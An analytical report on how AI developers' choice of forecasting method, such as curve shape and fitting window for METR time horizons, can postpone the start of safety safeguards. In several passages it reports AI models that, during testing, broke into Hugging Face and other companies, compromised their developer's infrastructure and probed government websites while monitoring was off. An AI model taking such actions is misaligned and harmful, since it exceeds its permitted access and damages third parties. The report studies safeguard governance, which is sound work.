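# Incentives for AI developers to choose forecasting methods that delay safeguards

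## How a forecast can decide when safeguards start

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Some companies use other names, such as responsible scaling policy or preparedness framework. Each framework pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger protection, such as knowing enough biology to help someone with modest expertise make a weapon. Safeguards are the protections the developer must then have in place, such as filters on the model's answers, closer monitoring of its use, or security strong enough to prevent the model from being stolen. Twelve companies had published a framework by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and laws in California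 and the European Union now refer to these documents.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term "if-then commitment" for a rule that requires stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. Designing, building and testing those safeguards takes months, and this period is called the lead time.

Anthropic's history gives a rough idea of how many months it takes to build safeguards. Its first policy, of September 2023, already described a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level 3) in some detail. According to an October 2024 entry in the company's log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), its teams were still building the protections against misuse. They already had a plan with four layers, from access controls to a rapid response for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The company switched ASL-3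 on in May 2025, seven months after that entry and twenty months after the first description. Its teams were not building for all of that time, since for much of it Anthropic saw no model that needed the safeguards. Still, "several months" looks like a fair guess for protections of this kind.

The lead time for more demanding safeguards is hard to estimate because developers often haven't decided what those safeguards will be. Anthropic deliberately left its higher levels largely undefined, and Stelling and colleagues found that developers tend to promise to develop mitigations without specifying them in advance.

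A framework needs a rule for when work on safeguards begins. The developer could start when a test shows that a model has reached the threshold for a dangerous ability, or when someone predicts that a model will reach it soon. The second kind of rule is a forecast trigger. It means the safeguards can be ready when the ability arrives, but the prediction depends on choices of method, and the developer who makes those choices usually also pays for the safeguards.

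### Why waiting for a test can be too late

If safeguards take nine months to build and the developer starts work on the day a test shows that its model has crossed the threshold, the model will be without adequate safeguards for nine months. That alone would be a reason to start earlier, but it assumes that the test gives a clear result as soon as the model crosses the threshold. Over the last two years, tests have often failed to do so.

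In the post introducing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the quick, easy tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic looked for better evidence, including by supporting a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish, so a developer that insisted on proof that a model had crossed a threshold would only have results for older models.

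Anthropic put the relevant safeguards in place as a precaution once it could no longer rule out that its models had passed the threshold. This is earlier than waiting for proof, but it is still a judgment about a model that already exists, so it leaves no lead time unless the safeguards are already nearly finished.

Harm can also occur during testing. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In effect, the safeguard was off because an informal forecast of the model's abilities was too low.

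If a model crosses the threshold early, its developer can close the gap by holding the model back until the safeguards are ready. Stelling and colleagues think that frameworks should contain this commitment. They also found that most companies qualify decisions of that size with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so it would be unwise to count on a pause. OpenAI did pause some of its training in August 2026, but only for about two weeks. A company facing a nine-month pause would have good reason to wish it had started work on the safeguards sooner.

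### The forecast trigger and the choices behind it

Put in one sentence, the trigger is: start building the safeguards once a crossing within the lead time is probable enough. Write T for the date of the crossing, t for today, L for the lead time and p for the required probability. Then work starts on the first day when

P(T ≤ t + L) ≥ p

Forecasters often give only a single predicted date. In that case, work starts when the predicted crossing is no more than L away. If the date is the forecaster's median, meaning the crossing is equally likely to come before or after it, this simpler rule is the same as the full rule with p set at 50%.

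The formula looks mechanical, but somebody has to supply the probability on its left-hand side and the number on its right. Besides the lead time, five choices go into this:

- The functional form is the shape of curve that the forecaster assumes for progress, such as exponential or S-shaped.
- The fitting window is the span of dates whose data the forecaster fits the curve to.
- The measure is the quantity that the curve tracks, for instance the length of task a model can finish or a combined score on many benchmarks.
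- The reference models are the AI models within the window whose results count towards the trend.
- The trigger probability is the p in the formula, or how likely a crossing within the lead time must be before work begins.

A specification is one complete set of forecasting choices. If a framework requires only that safeguards start when the developer forecasts a threshold crossing, whoever does the forecasting chooses the specification.

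### A running example

The example needs a measure of ability. The best-known one is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%) to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

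A model's time horizon measures how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between an hour and a half and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

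The METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A hypothetical developer has a current model at 27 hours and a framework with a threshold at 167 hours, which is a month of full-time work (a working year of 2,000 hours divided by twelve). The safeguards for that threshold have a lead time of 9 months. The threshold and lead time are invented for illustration, but a threshold in working hours is plausible because an early version of Anthropic's policy tested for autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

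If growth is exponential, the number of doublings between here and the threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them, and each doubling takes one doubling time:

months to crossing = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current time horizon)

With these numbers, the time remaining is 3.6 × log2(167 ÷ 27) months. The ratio is about 6.2, or 2.63 doublings, which at 3.6 months each take about 9.5 months. The lead time is 9 months, so the developer should start work on the safeguards in about two weeks.

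If the developer instead waits for a test to show the crossing, it starts work 9.5 months from now and finishes the safeguards 18.5 months from now. If training continues at the same pace during those nine months, the time horizon will double two and a half times, to around 945 hours, or more than five months of work. The developer will then have built protections for a model much weaker than the one it has.

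There may also be no test that could detect the crossing. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its collection had too few hard tasks. The 27-hour figure is based on newer, harder tasks. Observing a crossing at 167 hours would require tasks that take a skilled person about a month, and someone would have to measure how long they actually take, presumably by paying people to do them.

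The same arithmetic shows that nine months before the crossing, the time horizon should be 167 hours divided by 2 to the power of 2.5, or about 29.5 hours. A developer could write into its framework that work on the safeguards starts at 29.5 hours, without mentioning a forecast. This is a safety margin, which Stelling and colleagues recommend because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The margin still depends on a forecast, because its width depends on how fast the developer expects models to improve. If the doubling time were twice as long, at 7.2 months, the developer could wait until the time horizon reached about 70 hours and still have its nine months.

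In the base case, the developer should start work in half a month, because the crossing is 9.5 months away and the work takes 9. A small percentage change in either number would change that half month a lot. METR wrote in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and worse for the newest models. If the model's true time horizon were 54 hours, double the estimate, the crossing would be 5.9 months away and the work should have started three months ago. If it were 13.5 hours, half the estimate, the crossing would be 13.1 months away and the developer could wait four months before starting.

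The doubling time seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis and allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between one person and the next would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But a trigger this close to its deadline is sensitive even to a 10% change in doubling time. Honest work on the same data could give a doubling time of 3.24 months, which puts the crossing 8.5 months away and means the developer is already two weeks late, or 3.96 months, which puts it 10.4 months away and leaves the developer six weeks.

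### Where forecasts already appear in rules

Very few existing rules tie a safeguard to a predicted date. Several rules mention forecasts, but mostly as something a developer must record or consider.

The clearest legal duty to forecast is in the EU. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Signatories divide each serious risk into tiers, and Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires them to estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Signatories must justify the estimate and explain its underlying assumptions and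 uncertainties. They must also send their whole safety framework, including the estimate, unredacted to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

That is a real forecast with stated assumptions, but it doesn't trigger any safeguards. The neighbouring point, 1.1(2)(b), has the developer describe the mitigations it would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached", wording that suits a test rather than a forecast. The developer in the running example could write "we expect a month-long time horizon in nine to ten months", explain its reasoning, and satisfy the duty to estimate without having begun work on any safeguard.

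Elsewhere, the Code does require developers to act on what they foresee. A signatory must reassess its framework if it can reasonably foresee that a change in how it develops models will make a risk unacceptable, and the reassessment must consider the next 12 months of expected development. If the reassessment finds a risk that the developer will not follow its framework in future, the developer must make a plan to fix this. This is closer to a forecast trigger, but it specifies no lead time or probability, and "reasonably foresee" leaves plenty of room for argument.

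The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to a real rule of this kind. It requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached its top capability level, called Critical, or are "forecasted to reach" it. This is a forecast trigger, since a prediction is enough to require the safeguards, but the wording doesn't specify a forecasting method, how far ahead to look, or how confident the forecaster should be.

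Astra was the first test of this wording. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that Astra, then still in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did, because with the right tools and access the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. By Constantin's account, stricter monitoring had covered Astra's use of tools since August 7, more than three weeks before that conclusion. OpenAI therefore acted before it was sure, but it acted on early evidence about a model it had already built. That evidence gave it a few weeks of warning, whereas an extrapolated trend can give a developer nine months.

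It is unclear whether the phrase will survive. OpenAI announced in the same August statement that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out some early guidelines for what the company should document before it continues a training run, and described the framework that would codify them as still in progress. A requirement to make a documented safety argument before each run could partly serve as a forecast trigger, or it could replace the forecast with a judgment about the model at hand. Which of these happens depends on wording that OpenAI had not settled by then.

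Anthropic initially used a buffer measured in computing power. Its 2023 policy called for tests with a sixfold buffer, so that if a model passed as safe, a successor trained with six times the effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in training methods) should still be below the threshold. This buffer serves the same purpose as the 29.5-hour margin and relies on the same kind of unstated prediction, in this case about how much ability a given amount of extra training will add.

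A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own policy and found that it had fallen short on the buffer, among other areas. Its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic said that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

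Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this admission. The company had written a prediction into its safeguards policy, found that it did not know how to make the prediction rigorously, and used its own judgment instead. Nothing suggests that it chose a convenient answer. But when a rule requires a forecast and the field has no settled way of making one, whoever makes the forecast decides when safeguards start, and in all of these cases that is the developer.

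## What a developer gains and loses from a later forecast

A developer that makes its own forecast has a reason to prefer a late crossing date. The argument has four premises:

1. Safeguards cost the developer money, computing power and time against its rivals.
2. Much of the harm from starting them late falls on other people.
3. The developer chooses the forecasting method.
4. Outsiders cannot easily tell a self-serving choice of method from an honest one.

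If all four are true, the methods that developers choose will tend to give late dates.

A developer can have this motive and still forecast honestly. A developer with this motive has a conflict of interest, which means it gains from one answer, whether or not that changes its judgment. A judge whose sister is suing someone has a conflict of interest in the sister's case even if the judge would rule fairly, and asking the judge to step aside isn't an accusation. Likewise, a developer whose forecast turns out to be too late hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, because progress may have sped up after an honest analyst fitted the curve.

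### What safeguards cost

The most useful published figure comes from OpenAI, which extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests in which its stronger models use tools, after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute (compute used to run models) that it monitors. Constantin described this as a fifth of the machine, which is too high because the 20% applies only to the monitored part. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its computing, the overhead would be 5% of the total. The company has not disclosed the real share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026), and it says it won't pass the cost on to customers.

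Even 5% would matter to a company that is short of computing power. In September, OpenAI paused new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). During such a shortage, a chip that runs a monitor could be serving paying customers instead.

Lost time is harder to value in dollars. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Even after its two-week pause, its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic had said days before that it saw no need to pause, so OpenAI was losing time to its closest rival. OpenAI gave no dollar figure for these losses, and it had some reason to stress them after its recent serious breach.

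Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what a month could be worth. According to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November, the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. A developer would lose that much only if a safeguard stopped all its sales, and most safeguards don't stop any. For example, work on customer-facing products continued as before during OpenAI's August pause (Fortune, 2026).

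A delayed model is more likely to slow the developer's growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% over the previous quarter, or roughly 14% a month. If releasing a model a month late moved the whole growth curve back by a month, each later month would bring in about 12% less revenue, a loss of around $700 million a month at the third-quarter level. This estimate assumes that all the growth comes from new models, which is surely too strong, but it also leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the delay and never come back.

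Some safeguards affect what customers get. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI gave only a handful of partners access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The company warned that, for everyone else, Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop it, including work unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). A customer who loses a long-running task to a false alarm may well try a competitor.

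So the first premise is true, but the costs vary widely. Monitoring may take a few percent of a developer's computing power, while holding back a major model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a month. A later forecast postpones most of these costs but doesn't remove them. The developer saves the running costs during the delay. It may also hope that by the end of the delay the safeguards will be cheaper to build, or that a rewritten framework will no longer require them.

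### Who bears the harm

The incidents of 2026 support the second premise, at least for computer security. During testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and a second company, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). The hacked companies had no say in which safeguards the developers ran. The developers had switched some safeguards off for the tests, so a late forecast was not the main cause, but the incidents show that a missing safeguard can harm companies other than the developer.

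OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, and OpenAI then had to investigate, rebuild and pause. In an incident of this size, the developer may bear a large part of the total loss.

The premise is much stronger for the harms that safety frameworks mainly address. If a model helped someone cause an epidemic, nearly all the victims would be strangers to the company. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so beyond that point extra deaths and damage add nothing to its losses. OpenAI seems to accept that the current incentives aren't right, since the same document asks for government interventions that "shift incentives".

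### Who chooses the method, and who can check

The developer chooses the forecasting method, since neither the EU's Code nor OpenAI's framework prescribes one. But METR publishes its own estimate of the doubling time, and a developer that assumed one twice as long would have to explain why. The developer could still assume a slightly longer doubling time than METR's. In the running example, a 10% longer doubling time moves the start of work from two weeks away to six weeks away.

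Outsiders have trouble judging a developer's choice of forecasting method, partly because experts disagree about which method is right. A developer with a motive to forecast a later date can pick an assumption that some honest analyst would also pick. The developer also has better information than outsiders, because it sees the results of unreleased models and knows how long its safeguards take to build. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models".

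The Hugging Face breach shows how hard it is to tell whether a developer's incentives affected its forecast. OpenAI has said that it wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated it, and that it reduced other safeguards to test the model's hacking skills fully. Both explanations are reasonable. Leaving the monitor off also cost less, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that made the low estimate easier to believe, and there is no public evidence that it did.

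A track record would help show whether a developer's forecasts are biased, but only somewhat, because errors in AI forecasts are not independent. If they were, an unbiased forecaster would predict too late a date five times in a row only about 3% of the time. But one unexpected speed-up makes every forecast from the previous year too late, including those of people with nothing to gain. A better test is to compare developers with disinterested forecasters who had the same information, but such forecasters are rare.

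Outside assessors are getting better access. In November OpenAI let four outside groups work inside the company as assessors, under rules that include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, so an assessor might see the model's results without reviewing the forecast.

The law also affects how much outsiders can see, and developers lobby over it. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI has also announced support for California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. These positions can be consistent, since a company may want some kinds of audit and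 not others.

### Three ways the motive could reach the forecast

Even if every premise holds, a motive can affect the forecast only through some mechanism, which could be deliberate choice, motivated reasoning or selection.

Deliberate choice is the simplest of the three. Someone works out which method gives the latest date and uses it for that reason. Usually a few colleagues also have to keep quiet about it. The people involved may leave emails behind, and any of them could resign and talk. The secret would be hard to keep in a company full of people who worry about AI risk, so deliberate choice is probably the least common.

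People can engage in motivated reasoning without being dishonest. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only to the extent that they can find justifications that seem reasonable. Someone forecasting AI progress can find many such justifications. Suppose an analyst fits a curve and finds that the crossing is 8.5 months away, which means work on the safeguards should have started two weeks ago. Alarmed, the analyst rechecks the data, finds a good reason to change one assumption, gets 10.4 months, and stops there. Each step is defensible, but the analyst would not have rechecked the data if the first answer had been 10.4 months.

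An analyst who sincerely believes that a careful company must stay ahead also has a public-spirited reason to hope for a late date. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew an earlier pledge to pause, arguing that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals race, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the others do. A public-spirited motive could bias a forecast as much as money does, and it would be harder to notice in oneself.

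A developer can end up with a late forecast even if none of its analysts is biased, because managers choose which analysis to adopt. Suppose three analysts each honestly use one of the doubling times from the running example, which are 3.6 months, 10% less and 10% more. If managers adopt the analysis that lets work continue undisturbed the longest, they get the latest date, and the safeguards start about four weeks later than under the middle one.

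A company's structure can make it easier or harder for leaders to choose forecasting methods that delay safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Rejecting a recommendation in writing leaves a record, which should discourage leaders from choosing such methods. But if they can ask for another analysis before the group makes its recommendation, they can avoid leaving a record of a rejection.

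Staff turnover can also select for later forecasts. If analysts who predict early crossings become frustrated and leave, those who remain will give later dates on average, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### What pulls the other way

A developer also has reasons to avoid a late date, and some of them are strong.

**Legal liability.** The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3% of a year's revenue is about $2 billion. California's law on frontier AI caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the same pace. Both laws penalize a developer for breaching a duty, and a developer that gives reasons for a late forecast probably hasn't breached one. The EU's Code calls for developers to justify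 their estimates, which they can do well even if the estimates turn out to be wrong.

Victims could also sue. The threat of a lawsuit outweighs the gain from delay if the victims can trace the harm to the model, the developer can afford the damages, and a court is likely to find the forecast careless. A lawsuit by a hacked company with good server logs might meet all three conditions, but the victims of an engineered disease probably couldn't prove where the attacker got the instructions. Liability can also discourage developers from recording early forecasts, because an internal memo that predicts an early crossing would be excellent evidence for a plaintiff, and a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody write it.

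**Damage from incidents.** The direct cost of the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI was small. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate it probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The indirect damage was much larger, because OpenAI delayed its research and came under pressure from lawmakers. In September, OpenAI paused training again after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and it said it expected to need more pauses in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

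For computer security, then, a developer may already lose more from starting safeguards late than it saves. Incidents happen every few months, so the managers who chose the late date are still there when the damage occurs. A biological catastrophe might happen once or never, so a late start would look wise every year until one happened.

Skilled researchers are scarce, and many care about safety, so a developer that delays safeguards may lose staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams had all recently left, though Axios gave no reasons. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI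 delayed a later version of Astra in September because its own researchers had raised concerns. In that case OpenAI acted on an inconvenient internal analysis, which is the opposite of what we would expect if developers select the analyses that suit them.

Many people inside a company will notice if a new model behaves badly, but perhaps five will read the memo that sets a forecast's assumptions, and staff can't object to what they haven't seen. A company that releases models carefully therefore does not necessarily forecast carefully. Staff pressure outweighs the developer's gain from delaying safeguards when the forecast and its assumptions circulate widely inside the company and people who disagree can say so without having to resign.

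A company raising money benefits from telling investors that its models are improving fast. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list their shares. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suggests that warnings about dangerous models help the companies present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they need new money. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years. Whatever the motive, these statements favour early forecasts. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, company leaders' public forecasts have, if anything, predicted slightly faster progress than occurred.

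This incentive applies only if investors and regulators are given forecasts of the same measure. The developer in the running example would struggle to promise investors a month-long time horizon by next autumn and then tell a regulator that the same horizon is two years away. But if its threshold is about help with biological weapons, it can predict rapid progress in office work and slow progress in biology without contradicting itself, and both predictions may be right.

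Self-interest favours an early forecast for a developer that really will hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. Building the safeguards a month too early takes some extra engineering time, while keeping a finished model waiting a month for them could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The argument that developers benefit from later forecasts therefore largely fails for such a developer.

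How much a developer loses from a late forecast then depends on whether it expects to keep its commitments, since a developer that expects to release the model anyway loses little. Commitments to halt development when safeguards aren't ready are common enough to appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's framework promises to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but the commitment is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Anthropic has already withdrawn one pledge to pause, and most companies hedge theirs.

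OpenAI's early action on Astra counts against the cynical view that developers will choose forecasts that delay safeguards. But OpenAI acted weeks after the Hugging Face breach, while lawmakers and its own staff were watching. A developer may have to act on a forecast trigger when there has been no incident and the only sign of danger is a trend on a chart.

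## The shape of the curve and the years it is fitted to

The date a forecaster gets from a trend depends on the functional form (the shape of the curve) and the fitting window (the span of data). In the running example, either choice can move the crossing date by more than half a year, and with some shapes the crossing never happens.

### Exponential, faster and saturating growth

Write H(t) for the time horizon t months from now and H₀ for today's value. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, D:

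H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ D)

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis this is a straight line. METR uses this form, and so does the running example.

In faster-than-exponential growth the doublings get shorter, so the line on the same chart bends upwards. The simplest version adds a squared term to the logarithm:

log2 H(t) = log2 H₀ + at + bt², with b greater than 0

In another version of the curve, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the first time-horizon study, thinks there is a good argument for something like this. In a January note for METR, he wrote that an AI as general as a person would arguably have an infinite time horizon, in which case growth must eventually become faster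 than exponential. Nobody knows how soon that would happen, and in the AI Futures model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding, changing the number that controls this speed-up can move the forecast date anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

Saturating growth starts out looking exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, K. The usual formula is the logistic or S-curve:

H(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

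Here r sets the speed and m is the inflection point, the date when the time horizon grows fastest, in hours per month. On that date the time horizon is half the ceiling.

Long before the inflection point, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula reduces to K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt), which is ordinary exponential growth. The ceiling and the inflection date then affect the curve only through the product K × e^(−rm). A high ceiling with a late inflection gives the same early curve as a low ceiling with an earlier one, so fitting to early data cannot tell them apart. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves, since small differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. It also sees no sign that growth is slowing.

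The running example shows how little past data constrains the forecast. All five curves below pass through 27 hours today. The exponential and the three S-curves are also currently growing at a rate of one doubling per 3.6 months, and the accelerating curve's next doubling will take 3.6 months.

| Assumed shape | Time horizon a year ago | Crossing of 167 hours | Work on safeguards starts |
|---|---|---|---|
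| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 4.1 hours | in 8.7 months | 10 days ago |
| Exponential | 2.7 hours | in 9.5 months | in 2 weeks |
| S-curve, ceiling of 400 hours | 2.4 hours | in 11.1 months | in 2 months |
| S-curve, ceiling of 200 hours | 2.1 hours | in 15.6 months | in 6.6 months |
| S-curve, ceiling of 150 hours | 1.9 hours | never | never |

A year ago, all of these curves were within a factor of two of the exponential, which is roughly METR's usual error on a single model. An analyst with a year of data would struggle to rule any of them out. Yet if one of them is right, the developer is already late in building the safeguards, and if another is right, it never needs to build them.

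### Four shapes fitted to METR's data

The same thing happens with real measurements. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted online, uses a method from educational testing that estimates every student's ability and every exam question's difficulty together. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, with a random amount added because some one-hour tasks are much harder than others.

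The analysis then assumes that ability follows a curve over time, and fits four different curves. The "linear" curve corresponds to exponential growth in hours, because ability tracks the logarithm of the time horizon. The quadratic curve accelerates. The power law can accelerate or slow down, but the fitted version accelerates. The saturating curve levels off at a maximum ability. All four fitted about equally well. Their calibration was nearly identical, and their scores differed by at most about six points on a standard measure of how well a model predicts results left out of the fit.

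The curves' forecasts differ much more. On average, the time horizon reaches one month in September 2028 with the exponential, in January 2028 with the power law and in November 2027 with the quadratic. With the saturating curve, it almost never reaches one month. The ranges overlap, running from March 2028 to May 2029 for the exponential and from March 2027 to October 2028 for the quadratic. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, but the data had no effect on the estimate of that date.

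These dates are not directly comparable with the running example. The reanalysis estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, and the best models had time horizons of about five hours at the end of 2025. At that pace, the time horizon would reach 167 working hours in late 2027, so the September 2028 figure seems to count every hour in a month, not just working hours. That unstated choice would make the date about nine months later for a reason unrelated to the shape of the curve.

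A member of METR's staff replied that the reanalysis had left out useful evidence. METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and the staff member doubted that all four shapes would fit them, guessing that the exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. The objection is sensible because seven years of data make it easier to check whether the trend bends as much as a strongly curved shape requires.

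The author refitted all four curves to the full data, and the scores were even closer, within about three points. Including the older models worsened the fit of all four, because the trend has a visible kink around 2024 that no single smooth curve follows well. The early data therefore help less in choosing between the curves than METR's staff expected. A forecaster who sees the kink as part of a long acceleration will choose a bending curve, while one who sees it as a single change of pace will fit a straight line to the years after it. The bending curve gives the earlier date, though both forecasters are describing the same points.

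Newer measurements are weak evidence of acceleration. The reanalysis put the doubling time between 3.7 and 5.1 months, and Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months in November, just below that range. But METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which could easily explain such a small gap.

### An S-curve with its turning point in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the best-known case for saturation in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before they posted the paper. METR's study had mentioned S-curves but put the inflection point far in the future.

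The disagreement comes largely from how each side measured error when fitting its curve. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. On the original tasks, METR (2026) put GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes. A curve that doubles GPT-4's value is off by about 5 minutes, while one that misses the newer model's by only 10% is off by 17 minutes. After squaring, the second error counts about ten times as much as the first.

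The S-curve nominally covers seven years of data, but in practice it mostly describes the last year or so. Over that year, time horizons plotted on a linear scale in minutes rose in a nearly straight line, which the middle of an S-curve fits well. Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for the S-curve, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison isn't fair, since METR never tried to minimise that error and the S-curve has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

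The paper also gives a reason to expect a plateau, and this part is stronger. In its second model, an AI's time horizon is the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, and one takes off as the other levels off, so their product keeps climbing steeply. The paper proves that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one has passed its inflection point, and then plateaus. On this view, continued exponential progress depends on further breakthroughs as big as reasoning. The paper acknowledges that breakthroughs have been common for a decade, but there is no guarantee that they will continue.

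METR's later measurements went against both curves. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for a model released in April 2025 and 138 minutes for one released that August, so a curve with its inflection in June should level off at roughly three to five hours. About two weeks after the paper appeared, METR published an estimate of around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), in which METR's Ajeya Cotra revised her own forecast upwards, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the bottom of that range is above the ceiling.

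The two-technology model did better for a while. It put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July, then levelled off. In METR's November figures, time horizons were still doubling every few months.

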